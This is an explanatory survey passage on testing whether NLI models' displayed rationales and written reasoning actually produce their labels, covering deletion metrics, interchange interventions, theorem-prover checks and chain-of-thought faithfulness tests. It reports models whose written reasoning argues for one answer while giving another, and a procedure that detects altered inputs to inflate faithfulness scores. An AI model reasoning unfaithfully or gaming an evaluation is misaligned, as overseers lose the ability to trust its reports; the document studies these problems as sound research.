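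Harder test sets can miss unsound reasoning in an interpretable model, because the steps it displays behind its labels can be wrong even if every label is right. A classifier that labeled every possible sentence pair correctly could still produce those steps by label copying, and more varied pairs would never expose this. Harder test sets are mostly adequate for a model that outputs only labels, since someone who needs only the label would lose nothing by using a shortcut that never produced a wrong one.

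A defender of the reply could say that the classifier reasons well and only its display is faulty. That may be true, but then the display needs its own test. The tests could also include questions about individual phrases, as Srikanth and Rudinger's do. This would make the reply much stronger, but the evidence would no longer be sentence accuracy. Correct answers about the phrases also wouldn't show that the model used those answers to reach its sentence-level answer.

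Real tests also cover only a tiny fraction of possible sentences. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models can behave identically although one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. This applies to models that match on every pair in a test, since they may still differ on pairs outside it. If they gave the same labels for every possible input, neither would be more brittle.

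Lee and colleagues use NLI as a case study. Researchers found shortcuts in NLI through experiments and carefully chosen examples, so a shortcut that nobody suspected could go untested. Studying a model's internal workings might reveal such shortcuts earlier, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current methods are often unreliable. Changing the same internal feature can affect similar inputs differently, and several features can appear to explain the same behavior.

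## How can one test whether the displayed reasoning produced the label?

Agreement with human annotation can't answer this question, because a plausible reason may not be faithful and a faithful one may not be plausible.

DeYoung and colleagues report an example of reasons that were faithful but not very plausible. They tested e-SNLI models with two parts, one that selects words from the sentence pair and one that predicts the label from those words alone. A model trained only on sentence labels reached an F1 score of 0.90 on the labels, but its selected words matched the human highlights with a score of only 0.26. Another, trained on the highlights, scored 0.73 on the labels and 0.70 on the match. In both models, the displayed words were all that the second part received, so the better classifier was truthfully displaying reasons that people would mostly not have chosen. (Even this guarantee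 has a gap. The first part processes both sentences in full, so it could select a word such as "not" merely as a signal for contradiction.)

Testing whether a displayed reason affected the label requires changing the input or the network's internal states and observing the effect. Researchers have done both, changing the input by deleting or replacing words.

### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

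DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for this. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the full input x, and let r be the rationale:

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes the text the model used to choose the label. It should also have low sufficiency, despite the metric's name, because the rationale alone should support the label almost as well as the full text.

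Suppose a model gives the fishing-net pair a 0.90 probability of contradiction and displays "several men" and "one man" as its rationale. If the probability falls to 0.30 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Now suppose the model displays the word "net" from both sentences instead. Deleting it lowers the probability only to 0.88, and keeping only "net" gives 0.35. Comprehensiveness is then 0.02 and sufficiency 0.55, so "net" was probably not the reason. (The probabilities are invented.)

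A rationale that includes the entire input always has a sufficiency of 0, as a perfect rationale should, so the scores can only be compared between rationales of similar length. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over rationales of several lengths, the longest containing the top-ranked half of the words.

The table shows their results for three such methods on e-SNLI. Attention uses the weights a network gives to words when it combines them. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's representation. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered versions of the input.

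| Ranking method | Agreement with highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

All four rows are for the same classifier, so the sentence labels are identical. The words chosen by attention were hardly more comprehensive than random ones, and less sufficient. LIME did best, but it has an advantage on a deletion test because it also works by altering the input.

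On e-SNLI, LIME also matched the human highlights best. On film reviews, the two standards conflicted. Attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 to 0.280), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.129 to 0.187).

The main objection to these tests is that they produce text unlike the training data. Without its rationale, the fishing-net hypothesis becomes "There is holding the net." If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the loss of a reason. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, since those break sentences too, but deleting a noun usually does more damage than deleting "the." DeYoung and colleagues mention an alternative, ROAR, which retrains the model after each round of deletions. The model has then been trained on broken sentences, but it is no longer the model whose reasoning was in question.

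The oddness of the altered text also makes the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects altered inputs and treats them differently from ordinary ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly ranked words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. A developer who optimized for comprehensiveness could make a meaningless rationale look faithful.

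### Do the influential words match people's expectations?

*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compares the words that influence NLI models with the words people expect to matter. It uses Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained why the label was correct and why the model might have gone wrong.

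They measured influence with integrated gradients, which adds up how the output responds as each word's representation moves from a blank starting point to its actual value. Three of the researchers marked the words that the writer's explanation treated as important in 60 examples. The alignment score is the correlation between influence and importance, minus the correlation obtained with another example's explanation.

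| Model | Accuracy on Adversarial NLI | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 48.0% | 0.39 |
| ELECTRA, base | 52.3% | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, base | 50.5% | 0.31 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0% | 0.29 |
| BERT, large | 49.2% | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, large | 55.4% | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, large | 58.1% | 0.20 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.04 |

The most accurate model had the second-lowest alignment, and the base version of each of the three main networks had higher alignment than the large version. Across all the models, accuracy and alignment correlated at 0.42, but this came entirely from the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and did badly on both. Without it, the correlation was −0.04. Alignment didn't predict accuracy on the HANS challenge set either. However, an automatic version of the alignment score, calculated over all the examples that the models got wrong, did correlate with accuracy,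 at 0.39.

Prasad and colleagues measured alignment only on examples the models had labeled incorrectly, because explanations existed only for examples a model had gotten wrong. The study therefore can't show how often models reach a correct label for reasons people wouldn't expect. It also relies on integrated gradients to identify the influential words, so if that method misidentifies them, the alignment score will be wrong too.

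### Copying internal states between examples

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal states. Geiger and colleagues did this with MoNLI, whose sentence pairs differ by one word. A short procedure labels every MoNLI pair correctly:

1. Find the relation between the two words. For "plants" and "flowers," the first is more general.
2. If the sentence contains "not," reverse the relation.
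3. If the relation now runs from specific to general, answer entailment. Otherwise, answer neutral.

The team wanted to know whether BERT, after training on negated pairs, follows this procedure internally. They first used probes, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal states. They could read the word relation from 34 of the 36 locations they probed. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

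To find out whether BERT uses the relation, they performed interchange interventions:

1. Run BERT on a pair such as "The children are not holding plants" and "The children are not holding flowers," which is an entailment.
2. Run it on a second pair in which the first word is more specific, such as "pugs" and "dogs."
3. Run the first pair again, but replace the internal state at one location with the state from the second pair.

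If that location holds the word relation and BERT uses it, the label should change from entailment to neutral. Copying the state from a pair with the same relation as the first pair should leave the label unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues ran partial tests of all 36 locations and chose the most promising one, in the third layer at the hypothesis's substituted word. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted result, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Swaps that never affect the output would pass this test among examples with the same relation, so the team accepted only groups in which some swaps changed the label.

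Such groups are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million. But the four groups contain only 9% of MoNLI, and the largest covers just 13 of its 69 more specific words. BERT labeled 90% of the negated test pairs correctly, so it was right on a much wider range of examples than those where this experiment could confirm its reasoning. On the other examples, BERT may use shortcuts, or it may store the relation elsewhere. The search also wasn't exhaustive, so larger groups may exist even at the chosen location.

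In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) extended the method from words to phrases, using computer-generated pairs such as "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread," a contradiction. For each pair of matching phrases, they copied the state that might encode the relation between them and compared the new label with the one natural logic predicts. BERT, with 88.5% accuracy, matched the predictions on sizable groups of examples for almost every type of phrase. A recurrent network with 46.3% accuracy did so on much smaller groups.

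Accuracy and internal structure went together in this comparison, but the researchers used only examples that the network had labeled correctly, and even BERT matched natural logic on only some of them. Probes again gave overly generous results, detecting the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, while the swaps showed that only a few locations affected the label in the right way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training BERT with such swaps so that it represents these relations fully.

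These experiments copied whole states from fixed locations. Later methods first learn a transformation of the state and then swap only part of the result, because a network may spread one piece of information over many units. A learned transformation can be flexible enough to make the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In one of its experiments, 100% of the swaps had the predicted result in language models with random, untrained weights.

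Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. That assumption is reasonable for now, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception for variables that affect the output of a pretrained large language model.

### Removing a feature without effect

Another test is to erase a piece of information from the model's internal state and see whether accuracy falls. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) shows that this test can mislead. Its sentence pairs place two related terms in the same context, as in "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar." The correct label depends on only two features, the relation between the terms and whether the context reverses it.

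They trained probes to find each feature in the final internal state, then removed the directions the probes had used, repeating this until probes could no longer detect the feature. For a version of RoBERTa that started at 79.8% accuracy, the results were:

| Information removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word relation | +0.06 points |
| Effect of the context | −0.09 points |
| Both | +0.32 points |
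| The correct label itself | −1.57 points |

In the table, removing either feature made little difference to RoBERTa. Removing the correct label also made little difference, which suggests that the method removes too little. Rozanova and colleagues think the state stores the same information in many directions. So if deleting something has no effect, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using it.

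The opposite test, which kept only the directions found by the probes, was more informative. Accuracy rose quickly for the word relation. For the effect of the context, it rose only a little faster than with randomly chosen directions, so the evidence that the model uses this feature is weaker.

### Changing one feature of the sentence

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, took the same kind of sentence pairs and replaced either the words that differ between the two sentences or the context they share. Some replacements should change the label. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine," but "There's a cat on the tree" doesn't entail "There's a cat on the fruit tree." Other replacements should leave the label unchanged. A good model changes its prediction often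 when the label should change and rarely when it shouldn't.

The table shows five of the study's eight models. HELP is the downward-inference training set described earlier, and InfoBERT led the ranking for Adversarial NLI in January 2023. Accuracy is for two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The last column uses the study's summary categories, which run from lowest to highest.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Changes when new words require it | Changes when they don't | Response to relevant context changes |
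|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | 95.0% | 67.4% | 29.1% | low |
| BART | 93.5% | 61.8% | 34.2% | low |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 61.3% | 34.3% | lowest |
| BART with HELP | 72.7% | 76.6% | 26.8% | highest |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 73.8% | 75.4% | 27.6% | highest |

The three models with the best SNLI scores responded least to contexts that should have changed their answer. Training on HELP improved every causal measure in the table but lowered SNLI accuracy by about 20 points. RoBERTa without HELP training also ranked among the best at ignoring irrelevant context changes, but this shows little about its reasoning because it seldom reacts to the context at all.

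The replacements keep sentences grammatical but can make them strange, as in the new premise "All fruit study English." The table leaves out an ordinary BERT model, whose results are puzzling. Its reported accuracy on SNLI is 76.6% with two labels, but other BERT classifiers score about 90% with three, and merging labels can't lower accuracy. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in an earlier version titled *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, warn that NLI models use different labeling schemes, which could be mixed up.

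They also point out that a model may respond to the right feature in the wrong way. They suspect that RoBERTa chooses entailment whenever the premise word is more specific than the hypothesis word, whatever the context. Such a model would respond correctly to many word replacements but skip the half of the reasoning that depends on context.

### A test for models that label phrases

The same approach can test a model that displays phrase labels. If each label depends only on its own phrase pair, replacing one pair should not change the label of another. This test follows from the definitions and is not taken from a published experiment.

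In the fishing-net example, changing the hypothesis from "There is one man holding the net" to "There are men holding the net" should have these effects:

| | "Several men" and its match | "Pull in a fishing net" and its match | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | contradiction → entailment | entailment → entailment | contradiction → entailment |
| Label copying | contradiction → entailment | contradiction → entailment | contradiction → entailment |

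Both models give the correct sentence label before and after the change. Label copying fails the test because it changes the label of the net phrases although the phrases haven't changed. The variant that always puts the decisive label on the first phrase fails too. If "Several men are asleep" becomes "Several men are holding the net," its label for "several men" changes from contradiction to entailment.

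A model that processes each phrase pair separately passes automatically, as long as the replacement doesn't change how phrases are matched. For such a model, changing the premise phrase in the same pair is more informative. If the premise says "one man" instead of "several men," the label for "one man" should change to entailment. A model that treats "one" as a sign of contradiction would fail. SLR-NLI needs a further check because it compares every hypothesis span with the whole premise. Its label for "one man" should stay the same if the men in the premise are mending the net instead of pulling it in.

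Some changes in other labels are legitimate. Replacing "in a cave" with "at a baseball game" can change the meaning of "a bat" and therefore the correct label for the pair "a bat" and "an animal." Researchers would need to choose replacements that don't change the meanings of the other phrases, or have people check which labels should change.

An interchange intervention could test this without new sentences. In the phrasal model of Wu and colleagues, the global features of a phrase contain information from the whole sentence. A researcher could take "two dogs" and "animals" from a pair labeled entailment and replace their global features with those of the same phrases from a pair labeled contradiction. The phrase label should remain entailment. If it often changed to contradiction, this would be direct evidence that the global features carry the sentence label into the phrase labels. Wu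 and colleagues could only infer this from how accuracy and phrase scores diverged.

### Can interpretation serve as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue that studying a model's internal workings could become a form of evaluation in its own right if the resulting claims were falsifiable, reproducible across runs and inputs, and able to predict where the model will fail. They rate four families of methods, none of which clearly meets all three standards. One family, concept bottleneck models, computes labels from concepts that people have defined, much as phrase-based models do. It passes on falsifiability, gets a "maybe" on reproducibility and fails on prediction.

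NLI illustrates why such methods would be useful. Experiments with classifiers that receive only the hypothesis showed that SNLI contains a shortcut, but not that ordinary models use it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, which found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this shortcut. Researchers therefore have to test what a model uses. However, Lee and colleagues give no example of an NLI shortcut that researchers found through internal analysis before they found it by testing outputs, so discovering shortcuts this way is still mostly a hope.

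The MoNLI swaps come closer to meeting the three standards than probes do. They are falsifiable, because the procedure predicts the result of every swap. But Geiger and colleagues identified the successful groups after seeing the results. A predictive test would use some examples to identify which words BERT handles correctly, then check new swaps with those words.

Evidence that a model uses a step also doesn't show that its reasoning is correct. Before it was trained on negated pairs, BERT probably already used the word relation, but it ignored "not."

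## Does the problem persist when a language model writes out its reasoning?

Language models can explain an NLI label in ordinary sentences instead of phrase labels, so they can describe how "all" reverses an inference or how two facts combine, which the induction rule cannot express. But the problem persists. NLI models from 2018 often gave the right label with a wrong explanation, and reasoning models from 2025 sometimes write an argument for one answer and then give another. Much of the newer evidence comes from tasks other than NLI.

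### The first models that wrote explanations

Camburu and colleagues trained two kinds of model on e-SNLI. One predicts the label and then writes an explanation for it. The other writes the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone. The team graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit to those that gave only some of the required reasons.

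| Model | Sentence accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs that the label-first model labeled correctly, so even its correct labels usually came with a wrong explanation. The other two percentages appear to cover all 100 pairs. Choosing the model with the highest sentence accuracy would mean choosing the one with the worst explanations.

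The models also differ in ways other than the order of the two steps. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first model's settings based on its label accuracy, and the other models' settings based on how well they predicted human explanations. Only the third model uses attention, which helps it draw on individual words in both sentences.

The grading was also sometimes generous. In one pair, the premise is that a female doctor and her assistant are looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. One model's explanation, "A man is not a woman," received full credit, although the assistant could be a man.

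Automatic scoring would have missed the problem, because the label-first model's explanations matched human ones almost as closely as human explanations matched each other (22.40 versus 22.51 on a common measure of word overlap). *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers therefore usually compare just 50 to 100 e-SNLI explanations by hand.

Explanations are still harder to get right than labels. A model that received only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 labels right but only about 7 of the explanations. When Camburu and colleagues applied the label-first model to MultiNLI without further training, it got 57% of the labels right. Among the correctly labeled pairs they checked, fewer than 2% of the explanations were correct.

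When a model writes its explanation before its label, the label depends on the explanation's text, but not necessarily on its meaning. In one example, the premise describes three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis says they are putting out a fire inside it. An explanation-first model wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station," which "doesn't imply" that they are fighting a fire. The explanation is garbled, but "doesn't imply" is a strong clue to the correct label, neutral.

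Explanations in e-SNLI often contain wording that reveals the label. Given only an explanation, a network identified the label 96.83% of the time. A model could therefore do the written equivalent of label copying by settling on a label, choosing wording typical of it and filling in the rest with almost anything.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, tried to make the explanation-first model with attention contradict itself about the same premise:

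1. They took an explanation the model had written and created a conflicting statement, either by deleting "not" or by rewording the explanation to fit a different label.
2. A second network, trained to work backward from a premise and an explanation, wrote a hypothesis that might lead the model to make the conflicting statement.
3. They gave the model this new hypothesis with the original premise and checked whether it wrote exactly that statement.

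In one case, the premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow," the model predicted entailment, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside," it predicted contradiction, with the explanation that snowboarding is *not* done outside.

The search found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations from 9,824 test examples. About 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves roughly 443 pairs, or a success rate of 4.5%. This isn't the rate at which the model contradicts itself in normal use, because the search missed any contradiction with slightly different wording but also deliberately looked for contradictions. Three manual attempts to find contradictions failed.

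A contradiction shows that an explanation was unfaithful or that the model made a bad decision, but not which. This model's label, however, depends only on the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label. We don't know why the model wrote that statement.

### Checking an explanation by formal proof

Instead of grading explanations by hand, researchers can test them with a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs or checks them. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, count an explanation as valid if the premise and the explanation together imply the hypothesis. Their system works as follows:

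1. A language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formal logic.
2. The language model drafts a proof, and the theorem prover checks it.
3. If a step fails, the language model uses the error to revise the explanation, and the process starts again. The system allows up to ten rounds.

In one example, the premise describes a woman looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The original explanation said that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book, and the proof failed. The first revision added that a woman can be called a lady, but didn't connect looking through an album to being "with" a book. The second revision added that connection, and the proof succeeded.

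In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved the system by analyzing each sentence's grammar before translating it, adding checks on the translation and giving more detailed feedback. The table shows the share of explanations with a successful proof before and after repair, for 100 examples from each dataset. The researchers converted science questions from QASC and WorldTree into NLI pairs, which often require several explanatory sentences.

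| Dataset | 2024 system, GPT-4 | 2024 system, DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 system, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 36% → 84% | 25% → 69% | 41% → 95% |
| QASC | 12% → 55% | 4% → 38% | 17% → 90% |
| WorldTree | 2% → 37% | 3% → 31% | 7% → 73% |

The low starting rates don't mean that most of the explanations were bad, because the people who wrote the original explanations left out things that any reader would know. Translation was another obstacle. Llama 2 70B repaired only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations when it did everything itself, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translation.

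The high final rates don't show that an NLI model reasons well either. The system assumes that the hypothesis follows from the premise and rewrites the explanation until a proof succeeds. Language models can easily write steps toward a known answer, and *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has them do this in one e-SNLI prompt. A repaired explanation therefore gives a possible route from the premise to the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how a model reached its label.

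A valid proof can also start from a false statement. The 2024 team checked the repaired explanations by hand and found that all those for e-SNLI agreed with common sense, but about 2% of those for QASC contained a false statement, such as "all tetrapods have four limbs", which is wrong for snakes.

### Does the translation keep the meaning?

A theorem prover checks formulas, so its result applies to the original explanation only if the translation is right. An example in the 2024 system's instructions translates "Squirrels typically eat nuts for energy" into a formula that means every squirrel eats every nut. From that formula, a prover could correctly derive that a particular squirrel eats a particular nut, which the original sentence doesn't imply.

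The theorem prover can detect some errors, such as variables of the wrong type. It can't detect an "all" that should have been "some," because the resulting formula is perfectly good logic. The 2025 team therefore added a step in which a language model checks these quantifiers. They also removed this step to see what would happen, and counted the errors by hand in a sample of 100 translations. The results for DeepSeek-V3 were:

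| Dataset | Quantifier errors, with → without the check | Successful proofs, with → without the check |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 10% → 16% | 95% → 96% |
| QASC | 25% → 35% | 90% → 93% |
| WorldTree | 31% → 38% | 73% → 70% |

Without the check, translations got worse on every dataset, but the proof rate rose on two of them. The changes in the proof rate are small enough to be due to chance. Still, like sentence accuracy, the proof rate can stay high while the steps behind it get worse.

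The 2025 team also translated the formulas back into English and measured how similar the translations were to the original sentences. The average score on e-SNLI was 0.79, up from 0.67 for the older system. But a general similarity score may miss the errors that matter, since "all dogs bark" and "some dogs bark" make different claims but differ by only one word.

Researchers who translate mathematics into formal languages face the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) finds that provability is a poor test of whether a translation keeps the original meaning. *FaithformBench* (2026) requires a translation to preserve whether each step is valid, since silently correcting a bad argument hides the mistake.

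*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) checks translations in more detail by matching phrases in the informal statement with parts of the formal one and labeling whether each match keeps the meaning. Its benchmark has 4,982 annotated matches for 460 items. Checking the translation therefore also requires matching and labeling phrases, and the same human annotation.

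### Inserting a flawed argument

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not depend on that text. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that answer accuracy does little to show where a model went wrong. They propose process-based evaluation, which also scores whether the written steps are valid and faithful.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, test faithfulness by changing the reasoning:

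1. The model answers a question normally, which provides its original reasoning and answer.
2. The researchers ask the question again but place a plausible, flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning. The model continues from there.
3. A separate language model identifies which answer each part of the output supports.

The test includes only cases in which the inserted argument disagrees with the model's original reasoning. The model passes if both outputs are coherent and its reasoning or answer reaches a different conclusion after the insertion. An output is coherent if each part supports the same answer or openly explains a change.

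None of RFEval's seven tasks is standard NLI. In the closest ones, a model judges whether a statement follows from given rules or whether a table supports a claim. But the fishing-net pair can illustrate the test. Suppose a model originally predicts contradiction because of the number of men, and the inserted argument is that several men include one man, so the hypothesis is true.

| Model's continued reasoning | Answer | Correct label? | Faithful in RFEval? |
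|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | entailment | no | yes |
| Accepts the argument | contradiction | yes | no |
| Explains the flaw and returns to contradiction | contradiction | yes | no |

In the second row, the model gives the right answer after arguing for a different one. The third row shows a weakness in the definition, since the model openly rejects a bad argument but the published formula counts this as a failure because the model returns to its original conclusion. Some of the responses counted as unfaithful in RFEval may therefore show good reasoning, although most failures came from incoherent outputs.

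Han and colleagues tested 12 open models on 7,186 questions and found unfaithful reasoning in 49.7% of the cases they could score. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and Magistral-Small in 26%. The comparison leaves out the leading closed models because their providers make it difficult to edit the reasoning.

Training on final answers seems to contribute to the problem. Two models were given supervised training on written examples, then reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format. The reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Weak supervision of phrase labels has the same weakness because it also relies on final answers.

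Passing the test doesn't prove that a model followed the argument. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model received commonsense questions along with reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. It gave that answer 76% of the time. A model may therefore copy the conclusion without using the steps that lead to it.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the model normally needs its own reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced models' reasoning with dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this changed no more than 20% of the answers. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer often changed the result. The models may have reached an answer early but still been able to change it when given an opposing argument.

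### Are more accurate models more faithful?

Han and colleagues also compared accuracy with faithfulness across combinations of model and task. After they controlled for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

Twelve models and seven tasks provide at most 84 combinations, and the weighted analysis is equivalent to about 74 observations. This is enough data to make a strong link unlikely, and even a correlation of 0.31 would explain only about 10% of the remaining variation in faithfulness. A weaker link could have gone undetected, because with so few observations a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. (Both figures are calculated from the published results.) Results from the same or related models may also not be independent, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

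The controls remove the average differences between models, which a developer choosing a model would want to know. The analysis then tests only whether a model is more faithful on tasks where it is unusually accurate. The design may also weaken the correlation, because a model that faithfully follows a flawed argument gets the answer wrong.

Studies that compare models directly have had more encouraging results. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models wrote more faithful explanations on every measure they used. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which includes e-SNLI, tested whether a model's proposed edits to a text changed its own prediction. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

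But this pattern doesn't hold in every study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict their behavior, with no consistent benefit from size beyond a modest level of ability. In RFEval, the larger of two gpt-oss models was less faithful than the smaller one. The studies also measure different things, and a model can explain its answers well afterward without having followed the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

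### Right answers that the reasoning does not support

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches without inserting anything. They removed the final answer from about 65,000 pieces of written reasoning and had a language model choose the answer that the remaining text supported. The questions came from multiple-choice knowledge tests in six languages, not from NLI.

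The reasoning failed to support the model's answer in 1% to 3% of English cases and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean cases. Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest Korean rate, answered 77% of the Korean questions correctly, but its reasoning didn't support about 9% of those correct answers (calculated from the published rates).

These rates are uncertain because the automatic judge agreed with people on only 62.5% of the 24 answers used to validate it. The researchers also translated the Korean reasoning into English before judging it, so translation errors could account for some of the difference.

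Judging a right answer with a bad reason seems hard for language models in general. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write correct answers with deliberately flawed reasons and then judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' judgments matched their instructions with an average score of 0.58, and GPT-5 scored about 0. These questions weren't NLI either, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model to grade written reasoning without human checks.

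### When valid reasoning leads to a wrong label

NLI labels reflect how people ordinarily understand sentences, so reasoning can be valid in formal logic and still lead to the wrong label. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models decide whether the conclusions of 200 short arguments followed, a task close to NLI.

Four reasoning models did almost perfectly when formal logic and everyday judgment agreed, but much worse when they didn't. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, whatever comes after the condition. So the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 implies that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Few people would accept this inference, but the reasoning models accepted nearly all arguments of this kind. Ordinary language models told to reason step by step often came closer to everyday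 judgment.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with "some." People usually take "some students passed" to mean that not all did. Longer reasoning led GPT-5 and most of the open reasoning models tested to drop this assumption. When the researchers stopped the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an answer, the models started with the everyday reading and later switched to the literal one.

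This matters for pairs such as "Some students passed" and "All the students passed," which contradict each other on the everyday reading but are neutral on the literal one. The fishing-net pair could have the same problem, since several men literally include one man. A model that read sentences literally would have lower sentence accuracy even if every step of its reasoning were valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a model could score well on NLI by imitating people's mistakes.

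Longer reasoning can also lead a model to misread the text. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) examined cases from reading comprehension and stance detection in which a model answered correctly when it responded directly but incorrectly after reasoning. The reasoning was complete and logically consistent, but the model had misinterpreted the text.

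### Written reasoning compared with a fixed rule

A language model that writes out its reasoning can handle sentences on which the induction rule fails. For "The doctor near the actor danced," for example, it can write that the doctor was the one who danced.

A language model's written argument does not determine the sentence label in the way that phrase labels do under an induction rule. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a sports car is older than a jeep, which is older than a wagon. Researchers altered the model's internal state to push it toward answering "yes." The model still restated these facts correctly, but then accepted the claim that the sports car was the newest.

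Formal proof combines the strictness of a fixed rule with much of the flexibility of written reasoning, as long as the translation is right.
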